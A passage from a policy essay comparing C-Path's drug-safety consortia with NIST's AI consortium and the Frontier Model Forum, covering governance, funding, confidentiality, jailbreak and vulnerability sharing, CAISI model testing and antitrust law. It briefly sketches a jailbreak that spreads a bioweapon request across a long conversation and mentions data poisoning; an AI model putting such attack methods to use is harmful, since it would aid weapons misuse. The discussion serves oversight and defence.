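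C-Path used to leave drug development entirely to others, but its newer Translational Therapeutics Accelerator gives grants and advice to university researchers who are developing treatments. The programme gave out about $2.5 million in 2025, according to C-Path's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). The largest grant, $1 million, went to a project on type 1 diabetes, a disease for which C-Path also runs a consortium. These sums are tiny by the standards of drug development, but a successful treatment from the programme could compete with a member's drug.

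C-Path's members have some power over it. C-Path needed their consent for the new fees in 2012 and had to rewrite its agreements with them. In the kidney project, scientists from Merck and Novartis also led the group that examined their own companies' data. But members don't govern C-Path through delegates. Its directors have included the head of a Tucson investment firm and, more recently, Ronald Bartek, who co-founded a charity for patients with Friedreich's ataxia, a rare nerve disease.

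The most important limit on C-Path is that it cannot qualify a method itself. When the PSTC wanted to leave certain rats out of its analysis, the FDA put them back in. C-Path and the FDA are separate organisations, and under a later memorandum, the FDA's *MOU 225-15-017*, they deal with each other through named liaisons. C-Path's industry money is therefore less dangerous, because even if C-Path presents a member's method too favourably, it still has to convince the FDA, which can ask for the results for each animal.

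The FDA also has a stake in the outcome, because it has spent well over $100 million on C-Path since 2005 and would presumably like to see qualified tools in return. But it would also bear the consequences of accepting a poor kidney test, because its own reviewers would rely on that test when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to people.

### Open admission at NIST

NIST received more than 600 letters of interest in the consortium between November 2023 and January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). It announced more than 200 members in February 2024, and by May 2026 the consortium had more than 280 organisations.

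The NIST consortium's members are a mixed group. The first few entries in NIST's (2024) member list include Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, but also the chip maker AMD, Bank of America, a lobby group for banks, a business school, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions. The list also includes Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

Any organisation can apply if it has expertise, products, data or models to offer. Foreign organisations can join, but individuals can't. NIST screens every applicant using its internal procedures and chooses among complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. It now accepts letters from applicants all year and will probably review them twice a year. Applicants don't need a record of safe conduct or a model of their own.

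Members sign the consortium's cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST has published an evaluation copy of the original version. Under Article 3, each member pays $1,000 a year and receives no money from NIST. NIST chooses the steering committees, and its consortium manager has final authority. A member can argue for a project or against a method but has no vote that could bind NIST.

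The fee is too small to influence anyone. If 280 members all paid it, NIST would collect $280,000 a year, less than 0.02% of its annual budget of about $1.6 billion. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* gave that budget figure in February 2024 and reported that nobody knew where the money for NIST's AI safety work would come from. Some senators had asked for $10 million.

A shortage of money also creates dependence, however. NIST asks members to contribute models, data, computing infrastructure and rooms for workshops. Only a few developers can provide access to the most capable models, and one that dislikes a project's direction can slow it down by contributing less, even without a vote.

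### The 2026 rules on participants and public statements

Members lost some of their freedom in 2026, when NIST renamed the consortium and changed its purpose. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign a contract amendment accepting the changes. C-Path's companies were also asked to agree to new terms in 2012, but those terms concerned fees rather than the project's purpose.

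NIST published more detailed rules in July 2026. Each organisation must now name in its contract every person who takes part, including those who help only informally or temporarily and those who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or another member. A new participant must wait until NIST returns a signed amendment naming them, and NIST planned to handle such changes only after finishing the current round of amendments.

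Such a rule lets NIST know who sees what, which matters if members are to share anything confidential. It also makes the consortium slow. If a developer's engineer finds a fault in a test that a task group is working on, a colleague who knows the code but isn't in the contract can't help until the paperwork is done, even if explaining the fault would take only an hour.

In public statements, members may describe the consortium only with a short text that NIST wrote. Under the rules, "Any further public statements should not be made," and NIST promises to "take appropriate action" against members who go beyond the text. Members may repost announcements about the consortium on social media if NIST was the original source. A member that wants to publish an opinion piece has to send the draft to NIST, whose public affairs office reviews and clears it.

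NIST understandably wants to keep companies from advertising their membership as a government seal of approval, and the permitted text includes a statement that NIST doesn't endorse any product. But a ban on claims of endorsement would have been enough for this purpose. The current rule also covers a member who wants to say publicly that a task group has adopted a bad test.

In its early FAQs, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". By October 2026 it was offering members the complete list of ongoing activities, with their goals and outcomes. Outsiders will probably see the finished documents, but they may not learn which members objected to them. In the kidney project, by contrast, anyone can read how the FDA's reviewers disagreed with the PSTC.

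### The Forum's six members

The Forum is much smaller and harder to get into. Amazon and Meta have joined the four founders, making six members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. To join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a track record of safety, backed by documents, review processes and research, and clearly intend to contribute to the Forum's work.

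The Forum's safety condition, which the NIST consortium lacks, could give a newcomer a reason to improve its safety record. But the Forum answers to its members, so an applicant's competitors presumably decide whether that record is good enough. They might be too strict with a threatening rival or too lenient with a useful ally.

Each of the six companies has one representative on the board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives their job titles, none of which is a researcher's. Four of the titles contain the word "policy" or "affairs", including head of global affairs at Anthropic and head of national security policy at OpenAI. The other two representatives are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon Web Services.

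Specialists do some of the Forum's technical work, so the make-up of its board matters somewhat less. Experts from inside and outside the member companies meet in its biosafety group about every two months, and they helped to prepare the Forum's papers on biosafety. The Forum says it doesn't lobby, but the companies on its board still can. If the Forum were mainly a place for comparing tests, the companies would probably send at least a few people who run tests to its board.

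In their founding text of 2023, the four companies promised to set up an advisory board within months, with people from a range of backgrounds, to help guide the Forum's strategy. In 2024 the Forum announced a global advisory board with leaders from across the field. By September 2026 its governance page mentioned only the executive director and the operating board of member representatives. Outside advisers could have disagreed with the companies on the record, although they couldn't have overruled them.

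The members also pay for the Forum, which names their fees as its source of funds. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Philanthropists have contributed to its AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers. The next table compares how much money each body would lose if one member left. The averages for C-Path and the Forum assume that every member pays the same, which may not be true.

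| | Members | Yearly income | Average fee | Loss if one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Path, 2013 | about 41 companies | $7.5 million | about $61,000 | 0.8% |
| NIST consortium | more than 280 organisations | about $1.6 billion (all of NIST) | $1,000 | almost nothing |
| The Forum, 2025 | 6 companies | $3 million | about $500,000 | 17% |

C-Path got a third of its money from companies, so they could have crippled it by withdrawing together, but no single company could have done so. At the Forum, a company that left over a dispute would take about a sixth of the budget with it. The other five could easily replace that half a million dollars, which is very little for companies of their size. They might find it harder to restore the Forum's credibility as a body for the leading developers after one of those developers had left.

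### Whether developers can judge their own safety methods

The argument against letting the Forum judge safety methods is that the companies that use the methods pay its fees and fill its board. An unfavourable verdict hurts a company that uses the method, which may have to repeat its tests, delay a model or explain itself in public. People seldom rule against those who pay them and can dismiss them. The Forum is therefore unlikely to reach an unfavourable verdict, so outsiders learn little from a favourable one.

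The members are also rivals, which this argument omits, though most of it is hard to dispute. If Anthropic's test detects something that OpenAI's test misses, Anthropic stands to gain from pointing it out. Five companies could in principle outvote the sixth and declare its test inadequate.

But each of the five knows its own test may be next, and the companies meet repeatedly, so they have good reason to go easy on one another. Rivalry also helps only where the companies differ. If all six rely on a test with the same flaw, or would all find a stricter standard too expensive, nobody on the board gains from raising the matter. The public most needs a neutral judge in these cases.

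C-Path's history suggests that the argument puts too much weight on money. Its chief executive was already praising the kidney markers during the FDA's review, when C-Path still had its rule against taking company money. Apparently it was enough that C-Path had sponsored the project and wanted it to succeed. A Forum funded entirely by charitable grants could favor its own methods just as much, and its board would still consist of the developers. The argument still holds, but control of the board and a stake in the project matter more than the fees.

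Developers can reasonably reply that nobody else can do the job. Safety tests for advanced models have to work on those models, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and the developers own the models. They also employ many of the people who know how the models fail. The Forum makes a version of this point when it says it draws on its members' "technical and operational expertise". On this view, a neutral body without access to the models would give impartial verdicts on methods it didn't understand.

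This shows that developers have to supply evidence and explanations, but not that they have to decide what the evidence proves. In the kidney project, Merck and Novartis also had nearly all the data and knew their markers better than any official did, but the FDA's reviewers could still check their analyses.

Some of the expertise is outside the companies. Apollo Research and Gray Swan test models professionally, CAISI evaluates them for the government, and the Forum pays outside groups to build tests.

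The reply is stronger on access. The FDA can insist on data because a company needs its permission to test a new drug in people. An outside judge of AI tests, even one that takes no money from developers, mostly depends on their goodwill, and they can stop cooperating after a harsh verdict. This problem affects NIST as much as it would affect a charity.

### Whether a government agency is neutral

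NIST doesn't sell AI models or need its members' fees, so it has little reason to favour one American developer over another. In this respect it is probably more neutral than C-Path. But C-Path sets its own purpose through its board, while the government sets the consortium's.

The consortium began as part of President Biden's programme for safe and trustworthy AI. Under his successor, NIST removed safety from the consortium's statement of purpose, and it now warns applicants that activities may change with the priorities of the US government. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the 2026 notice, *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, the requirements for classified and national-security work would be settled only after the launch.

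NIST's manager has the final authority in the consortium, and members cannot insist that a project continue. For example, a task group might spend a year on a test for whether AI systems treat job applicants fairly. If a new administration then took office and NIST dropped fairness from the list of fields in which it wants expertise, the work could end, even if the test was sound and nobody at NIST had shown bias towards a company.

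A developer deciding whether to share its methods has to take this into account. Even if it trusts the NIST staff it knows, it may hesitate because it cannot tell what the next administration will want from the consortium. It may contribute a good test to a project that nobody finishes. A company that neglects safety can also wait for a friendlier government.

The 2026 purpose also includes promoting American AI technology, which is awkward for a convener whose members may come from abroad. If a task group had to compare an American test with one from a foreign company, that company could reasonably question NIST's impartiality.

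Drug regulation has these problems too. *Worst of Both Worlds* (Finley, 2026) argues that the FDA's funding exposes it to capture by companies without protecting it from interference by the president. The industries it regulates provide nearly half of its budget, mostly through application fees. If Finley is right, C-Path, a convener that takes company money, passes its results to a regulator that also takes company money.

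Two differences still favour the drug model. A company that wants to sell a drug must pay the FDA's fee even if it dislikes the agency's decisions, whereas a member of the Forum can leave. Also, the FDA's duty to judge whether drugs are safe comes from acts of Congress, so a president cannot remove it by publishing a notice, which is how NIST rewrote the consortium's purpose.

C-Path is also less dependent on the government than the NIST consortium. If the government stopped paying, C-Path would lose 43% of its income, but it would still exist, with its own board, databases and contracts with members. The NIST consortium is a set of contracts with NIST, so nothing would hold its members together without NIST.

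### Sixteen companies or 280 organisations

C-Path's kidney project had a narrow task and a limited number of participants. Sixteen drug companies belonged to the PSTC when regulators accepted the rat markers in 2008, and these companies and their partners involved over 200 scientists. Nearly everyone in the project had a use for a better safety test and could contribute something to one.

The companies also needed one another. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, an overview of the project, explains that a safety biomarker requires data on many compounds, from both animals and people, and that one company can't easily pay for all of it. Rights to the markers were also spread across many companies. C-Path's project page, *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, reports that members shared data from more than 90 animal and laboratory studies and more than ten clinical studies to support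 the markers they took to regulators.

The same exchange would be hard to achieve among 280 organisations. A PSTC company that admitted to a weak test told fifteen others, most of which also had weak tests. In the NIST consortium, a developer could be telling 279 others, including customers, critics and firms that sell competing tests. Most of them have no frontier model and so couldn't make a comparable admission, which means they would get most of the benefit while the developer took most of the risk.

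NIST accepts members first come, first served, so a project to check a particular test may not get the organisations with the relevant models and data. C-Path usually starts from a problem and gathers the companies that have it. For instance, its 2026 coalition for alternatives to animal testing had eight members in June, according to C-Path (2026), and seven were companies in that business.

But the comparison is slightly unfair to NIST, because C-Path is also large. It works with more than 1,600 scientists and representatives, divided among 26 consortia and programmes. NIST is dividing its members too, and in July 2026 it was preparing six groups. One of them, on chemical and biological security, has a fairly narrow subject. If a handful of developers and outside specialists used that group to check one test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen, they would work much as the PSTC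 does.

Most of the groups, however, have looser aims. One is to draft standards, another to write templates for documenting AI systems, and a third to identify "gaps, barriers and open questions" in the evaluation of AI. This work can be useful, but no outcome would clearly count as failure. By contrast, anyone could see whether the PSTC had persuaded the regulators that KIM-1 detects kidney damage in rats.

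An advantage of a large membership is that it includes people who bear the risks. A union may ask what a hiring system does to workers, and a bank may know how a model fails when customers use it. Developers might not think of these problems or might prefer not to. The Forum's six members are all in the same business, and nobody on its board has the job of raising such problems. At NIST, though, a broad membership matters only if the steering committees are broad too, and NIST decides who sits on those.

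### How neutral the two AI bodies are

NIST is a neutral manager of the consortium as far as the companies are concerned. It doesn't compete with them or regulate them, barely depends on their fees, and can overrule them on any question. It matches C-Path on these points and does better on money. But it is not neutral towards the government, which can change its purpose and has done so, and new limits on what members say in public make it harder for outsiders to notice when this affects the work. A developer could reasonably trust NIST to manage a short technical project with a fixed question. Trusting it with a project that needed ten years, as the human kidney markers did, would be riskier.

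The Forum is not a neutral broker, because although it sells no models itself, six companies that do fund and oversee it, and no outside authority has to approve its conclusions. It is fairly open about this, describing itself as "industry-supported". Developers can still use it to compare notes, and its small membership probably makes it better suited to frank discussion than the NIST consortium. When the Forum recommends a safety method, however, outsiders should read the recommendation as the shared opinion of the companies that use the method.

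## What members may show one another

When companies say they share safety information, they may mean different things. A company can publish a result, such as its model's score on a test. It can privately warn a rival of a threat, such as a new jailbreak. Or it can pool its raw data, giving others the result of every case so that they can redo the analysis and see where the company's method fails.

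A company can publish many findings and share many warnings without showing outsiders how good its tests are. Suppose a developer has a filter that stops 90 of the 100 jailbreaks it knows about. It can publish this 90%, but outsiders can't tell how hard those 100 were to stop. A rival then warns it about 50 other jailbreaks, and the filter stops only 20 of them, which lowers its total to 110 out of 150, or 73%. The developer doesn't have to tell anyone about the lower figure. If the two companies pooled their results, each could see which attacks got past the other's filter and whether both filters missed the same ones.

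The next table shows what each body's rules allow.

| | C-Path | NIST consortium | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a result | Yes | Yes, after a 30-day review | Yes, except for what is too sensitive |
| Warning a rival | Not its purpose | If the warning is confidential, only under the members' own agreement | Yes, on three kinds of risk |
| Pooling raw data | Yes, if the data are precompetitive | If the data are confidential, only under the members' own agreement | Partly, and only if members choose to |

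### What drug companies hand over at C-Path

The Alzheimer's database is C-Path's clearest example of pooling, since it combines its members' patient records. The kidney project involved less pooling, because regulators examined the raw data from Merck and Novartis more closely than the two companies examined each other's.

Suppose a company has given a kidney poison to 60 rats and wants to contribute the study to the PSTC. It can name a well-known poison, such as cisplatin, but may use a code name for one of its own compounds, as Merck did. C-Path then combines the study with those of other members and sends the package to the regulators. The FDA's reviewers can ask for the readings from each of the 60 rats and recalculate the company's figures. If the regulators accept the marker, even companies that contributed nothing may use it.

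By the end, the company has revealed how well its test works but very little about its drugs. An AI developer can't separate its test from its product so easily, because testing a model's safeguards shows how to attack the model. People could also use a working jailbreak to cause harm, which they couldn't do with kidney readings from 60 rats. AI developers therefore have a better reason than drug companies to keep their raw results private. That reason weakens once a developer has closed a gap or retired a model, because the old results are then less useful to an attacker, though similar attacks may still work on the next model.

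Patents are another source of distrust. A drug company that shares data to help improve a test may worry that a partner will patent the result and keep everyone else from using it. According to Citeline's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*, the PSTC let companies patent the safety tests that came out of the collaboration but required them to give the other members access. A ban on patents might have kept away the companies that had invested most in their tests.

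The rule protects members better than it protects outsiders. The FDA could accept a test whose owner won't license it to a small company outside the PSTC. Access also may not be free. Still, the rule removes one reason for a company to stay out, and a company worried about a patent can join.

### What NIST may pass from one member to another

Articles 4 and 5 of the consortium's 2023 contract, the CRADA, govern confidentiality, publication and inventions. NIST does not pass one member's proprietary information to non-federal members, which include all of a developer's competitors. Members who want to exchange such information have to make their own agreements.

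The rule makes it safer for a developer to talk to NIST. If OpenAI explains a confidential test to NIST's staff, they won't give it to Google. But the rule also means that the consortium's contract does not by itself let OpenAI and Google examine each other's tests, and letting members do this is the part of C-Path's design that matters most here. NIST could perhaps compare two confidential tests and publish a conclusion that reveals neither, but the companies would have to trust its analysis without seeing each other's data.

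Members can make side agreements, but these take work. Six developers that wanted to exchange tests could sign one joint agreement or fifteen separate ones. Separate agreements between every pair of the 280 members would total 39,060, so in practice only small groups could exchange anything confidential. Even a small group may need a long time to settle the terms. The Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what members could share and which legal protections they needed.

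The contract allows more sharing of finished work. NIST publishes the consortium's collective results after a 30-day review, which presumably gives members a chance to spot confidential material. Inventions go into the public domain, so even companies that never joined can use them. For a safety test, this is a better rule than the PSTC's, because nobody can own the test and refuse to license it. However, a company with a promising test may prefer to develop it on its own, so that it can still patent it. It is unclear how much this matters for AI. Developers probably care more about keeping their methods secret than about patenting them, but publication rules out both.

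NIST also can't promise complete secrecy. As a federal agency, it is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but a developer that gives NIST a long list of its model's failures has to consider whether the exemption would cover all of it. C-Path, as a private nonprofit, doesn't have to answer such requests, although the FDA does. NIST tells applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest, and it will not treat anything in the letters as proprietary.

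The last restriction excludes results on a specific model that raise national-security concerns. Members can discuss how to test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but if a test shows that a particular model does, they have to take that result elsewhere. Under a similar rule, the PSTC could have discussed how to measure KIM-1 in general, but not the most alarming results from its members' own rats, which it needed to show whether a marker works.

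### Whether the 2026 amendment changed these rules

Members who joined before May 2026 had to sign a contract amendment that NIST said would reflect the consortium's "refocused direction". NIST sent the drafts directly to members, and it makes the new contract template available to qualifying applicants. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare the new text with the 2023 articles. Members can, but the new limits on public statements probably keep them from explaining the differences.

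NIST's public guidance on the amendment covers who may take part and what members may say in public. It mentions no change to the rules on confidential information, publication or inventions. This is only weak evidence that those rules stayed the same, since NIST wrote the guidance to answer members' practical questions, not to list every clause. The 2023 articles are still the best guide to what members may show one another, but it is unconfirmed whether they still apply after the amendment.

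National security is the most likely exception. According to PolicyRisk, the May 2026 notice allows for separate national security research groups, which need extra security measures and whose members NIST alone chooses. The 2023 contract required sensitive results on particular models to be handled outside the consortium. If the new groups may handle such results, a few developers could compare their most worrying findings there under NIST's supervision. But the notice may mean something narrower, such as research on methods that doesn't involve named models. NIST's announcement fits either reading.

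### CAISI's separate agreements with developers

For now, sensitive tests of particular models take place under agreements between individual developers and CAISI, NIST's unit for testing AI models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first two, August 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the unit, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The companies and the government were also to study together how to evaluate and reduce risks.

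NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated theirs to match President Trump's AI Action Plan. That made five developers in all, and all but xAI belong to the Forum. The Forum's other two members, Amazon and Meta, were not among the five.

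Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't measure a model's knowledge if it refuses to answer. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

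CAISI therefore sees how rival models behave when the same examiner tests them, which no developer can see. It might notice, for example, that one attack works on models from three companies. NIST describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing and leading to voluntary product improvements, but not as giving developers access to their rivals' results.

Publication could partly make up for this, as it did in the kidney project, but the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had started asking why. CAISI also had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the unit's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness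 to the president could bring attention and money to the unit, which gets only $10 million a year.

The arrangement is also fragile because the testing is voluntary and Congress had not given CAISI a permanent legal basis when the May agreements were signed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts. The administration finished the system's framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Outsiders could not then check what developers would be asked to show the government, or whether the government could share that information with other developers.

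A CAISI project might eventually make pooling easier. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If that works, one developer might be able to run its test on a rival's model and learn the result without either company seeing the other's secrets. Drug companies got a simple version of this protection by using code names, but AI developers need a technical method.

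### What the Forum's members tell one another

The Forum started with warnings about problems its members had already made public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum briefed members on the main lessons and helped notify researchers at the other companies. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share more, which the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

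The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including information about who is behind an attack and how they are going about it.
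- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also lists nine permitted uses for information a company receives, all tied to safety and security. For instance, a company may use a jailbreak it receives from a rival to strengthen its safeguards, add it to its tests, or generate artificial training examples from it so that its model learns to resist similar attacks. The list doesn't include using the information to build a more attractive product or to tell customers that a rival's model is unsafe.

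These limits address developers' fear that rivals will use a disclosed weakness to embarrass them. A developer is more likely to reveal a weakness if its rivals have agreed in advance not to do this. The PSTC solved a similar problem by keeping products out of the discussion. The Forum's bolder approach lets members discuss their products' flaws but restricts how they may use what they learn. It depends more on trust, because a company can't easily find out how its rivals used what it told them.

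The Forum argues that limiting the scope to a few well-defined risks lets it bring together the people who build the defences without making them sort through irrelevant material. This is sensible, but it leaves out much of what the public might want developers to compare. For example, a better way to measure whether a model gives biased advice about job applicants would not obviously fit any of the three categories. It is also unclear how far the agreement covers the quality of a company's tests. A company can tell its rivals about a jailbreak without saying that its own test missed it for six months, which they would need to know to judge the test.

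The Forum also wants to keep this exchange separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body of a serious event. It argues that companies would share less if taking part exposed them to reporting duties. That is probably true of near misses, which companies might otherwise keep to themselves. But a developer that has suffered a serious breach should have to report it to the authorities whether or not it has told its rivals through the exchange. The Forum's distinction between the two channels allows for such a duty.

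### How much outsiders can verify

The evidence that the agreement works comes from the Forum. In February 2026, nearly a year after the signing, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including "jailbreak repositories" (collections of known jailbreaks) and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts (questions that both a legitimate researcher and an attacker might ask). In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

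The Forum's account is plausible. A company that receives a working jailbreak from a rival will probably try it on its own model and fix what it finds, if only to avoid embarrassment later. But the Forum did not say how many warnings were shared, how many fixes followed or how many companies took part, and it described no specific case. Its account is consistent with all six companies contributing every week, and almost as consistent with a couple of them handing over one large collection while the rest mostly listened.

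Secrecy explains only part of this. Publishing a jailbreak that still works would be reckless, and naming the company that reported it might discourage the next report. Publishing a yearly total of reports would avoid both problems. CAISI announced how many evaluations it had completed, even though it works on unreleased models, sometimes under classified conditions.

The agreement also gives each company a reason to share less than it receives, because a warning helps the other five but reveals the sender's own weakness. The Forum describes the sharing as voluntary, with no minimum contribution. The small membership helps, because the companies can see if one of them never contributes and may share less with it. In a group of 280, a silent member would hardly stand out. Outsiders don't know whether this pressure works, though the Forum's staff presumably do.

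Companies outside the Forum get no warnings under the agreement, although an attack on one developer's model may work on theirs too. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. It was still working on this in May, and by late June its overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed no announcement that the pilot had begun. xAI would be an obvious candidate, since it already lets CAISI test its models. The pilot would show whether companies are willing to warn a competitor that doesn't sit on the Forum's board.

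### Where a new jailbreak would go

A developer that belongs to both AI bodies might find a jailbreak that gets its model to help with a biological weapon. It could fix its own model at once, but other companies' models may have the same weakness.

The Forum offers the quicker route. The jailbreak is a vulnerability under the 2025 agreement, so the developer may share it confidentially with the other five members. Each of them can try it on its own models, repair the safeguards and add the attack to its tests. If it works on two of the five, those two companies learn that their tests missed something, and they may tell the others. But the Forum describes no duty to report back, so the first developer may never learn how many models its warning helped to protect.

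In the NIST consortium, the developer can tell NIST about the jailbreak in confidence, but NIST won't pass the details to the other companies. Because the finding concerns a specific model and a biological weapon, it probably doesn't belong in the consortium, at least under the 2023 contract. If the developer has an agreement with CAISI, it can report the jailbreak there, and CAISI can examine the model. The developer's rivals still won't learn about the jailbreak unless somebody tells them another way.

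The developer can bring the general lesson to the consortium. Perhaps its test asked the model one question at a time, while the jailbreak spread a dangerous request over a long conversation. The consortium's group on chemical and biological security exists to share insights on measurement, so the developer could explain there why tests with single questions are not enough. Another group listed by NIST works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on several weaknesses of language models, including their susceptibility to attack. Either group could turn the lesson into a better testing method, and after the 30-day review everyone could read it, including developers that belong to neither body.

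Improving a test takes much longer than issuing a warning, but it could do more good in the long run, since a better test may catch many attacks while a warning stops one. The Forum and the consortium would therefore complement each other if developers used both. However, neither body would produce a public record, like the one from the kidney project, of whose tests caught the jailbreak and whose missed it.

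### How far each AI body has adopted pooled data

The NIST consortium has not adopted C-Path's pooling of confidential data. Its 2023 contract leaves such pooling to side agreements between members, and the most sensitive results on particular models go elsewhere. The contract is well suited to developing methods in the open, and its rule on inventions serves outsiders better than the PSTC's patent rule did. Although the contract makes this harder, a small group of developers could still sign a side agreement and check one another's tests with NIST's help. The 2026 amendment may have made such an arrangement easier or harder.

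The Forum has adopted part of this practice. Its members may give one another test materials, such as collections of jailbreaks, which each company can use to find weaknesses its own staff missed. This is a check by rivals, and on dangerous flaws it may go further than anything Merck and Novartis did for each other. But each company can keep its score private, so although the exchange can make members' models safer, it doesn't let the public tell which of their safety tests work.

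## Which cooperation between rivals antitrust law allows

Joint safety work becomes an antitrust problem when it replaces decisions that each company should make alone, such as what to sell, at what price and when. If OpenAI and Google compare their tests for a dangerous capability, each still chooses when to release its next model. But if they agree to release nothing until both have passed a test, customers lose the benefits of competition between them, even if both companies want to prevent a disaster. Most real arrangements fall between these two examples.

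### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Some agreements, such as fixing prices, dividing up markets or limiting output, are illegal per se, meaning regardless of their actual effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

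The choice between the two usually decides the case, and it depends largely on whether the restriction serves real joint work. A promise to keep a partner's test data secret restricts the company that makes it, but without the promise the partner wouldn't share the data. A bare promise to produce less serves no joint work. Holland & Knight draws the same contrast for AI, between developers that agree to slow down together and developers that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own schedule.

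In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that competitors can't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Under this rule, an AI developer can defend joint testing by arguing that it gives customers better models, but it would have trouble defending a restriction by arguing that the race to build models is unsafe, as many people in the field believe.

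The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and the states can all bring antitrust cases. Private companies and customers can also sue, and those that win can normally recover three times their losses.

### What the research act gives a joint venture

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this risk for companies that do research together. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and its definition of research includes testing and the exchange of research information. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a private plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times that loss.

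The act doesn't make a venture legal, and Holland & Knight call its protection "partial". Anyone who could sue before can still sue, and a court can still order the partners to stop. The limit on damages covers only what the partners disclosed. The government publishes their names and the venture's aims, so a group that wants to stay secret can't use the limit. The act also doesn't cover exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the research doesn't require, or most agreements that restrict what the partners research on their own.

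Partial protection may be enough for a few AI developers that want to check one another's tests. A project to compare methods for measuring whether a model helps people make a pathogen looks much like the research that Congress meant to protect, but the act would not protect a promise to train smaller models.

### A CRADA, a government convener or a nonprofit gives no immunity

None of the three bodies can exempt cooperation between companies from antitrust law, though companies sometimes assume that a government contract or a neutral host will do so.

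Members of the NIST consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The statute behind these contracts lets federal laboratories do research with outsiders but doesn't exempt those outsiders from the Sherman Act. The contract does lower the antitrust risk in practice, because NIST keeps each member's proprietary information from the others, so competitors can hardly use it to coordinate. A side agreement in which members exchange confidential tests is an ordinary contract between rivals and lacks this protection.

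Government encouragement doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their programme. The Supreme Court said that only the procedure set by Congress could have given them immunity, and they hadn't used it. This matters for the accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The president's presence at the signing would probably make his Justice Department reluctant to object to those meetings, but it wouldn't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

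A nonprofit broker such as C-Path can collect studies from competing companies, remove anything commercial and pass on only what the project needs. But nonprofits can break antitrust law too, as the engineers' society did. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held another nonprofit, which wrote safety codes for boilers, liable for what its volunteers had done. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on the relevant subcommittee and helped draft a letter asking the nonprofit about a newcomer's competing device. The subcommittee's chairman, who had discussed the matter with the company beforehand, wrote a reply implying that the newcomer's device was unsafe, and the company's salesmen used the reply to put off customers.

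The Hydrolevel case illustrates a risk for all three bodies, especially the Forum, because its board consists of competitors. C-Path's kidney project ran a similar risk because its co-chairs came from Merck and Novartis. The FDA's review made abuse less likely, because nobody at Merck could have declared a rival's marker unsafe in the FDA's name.

### A shared marker of kidney injury

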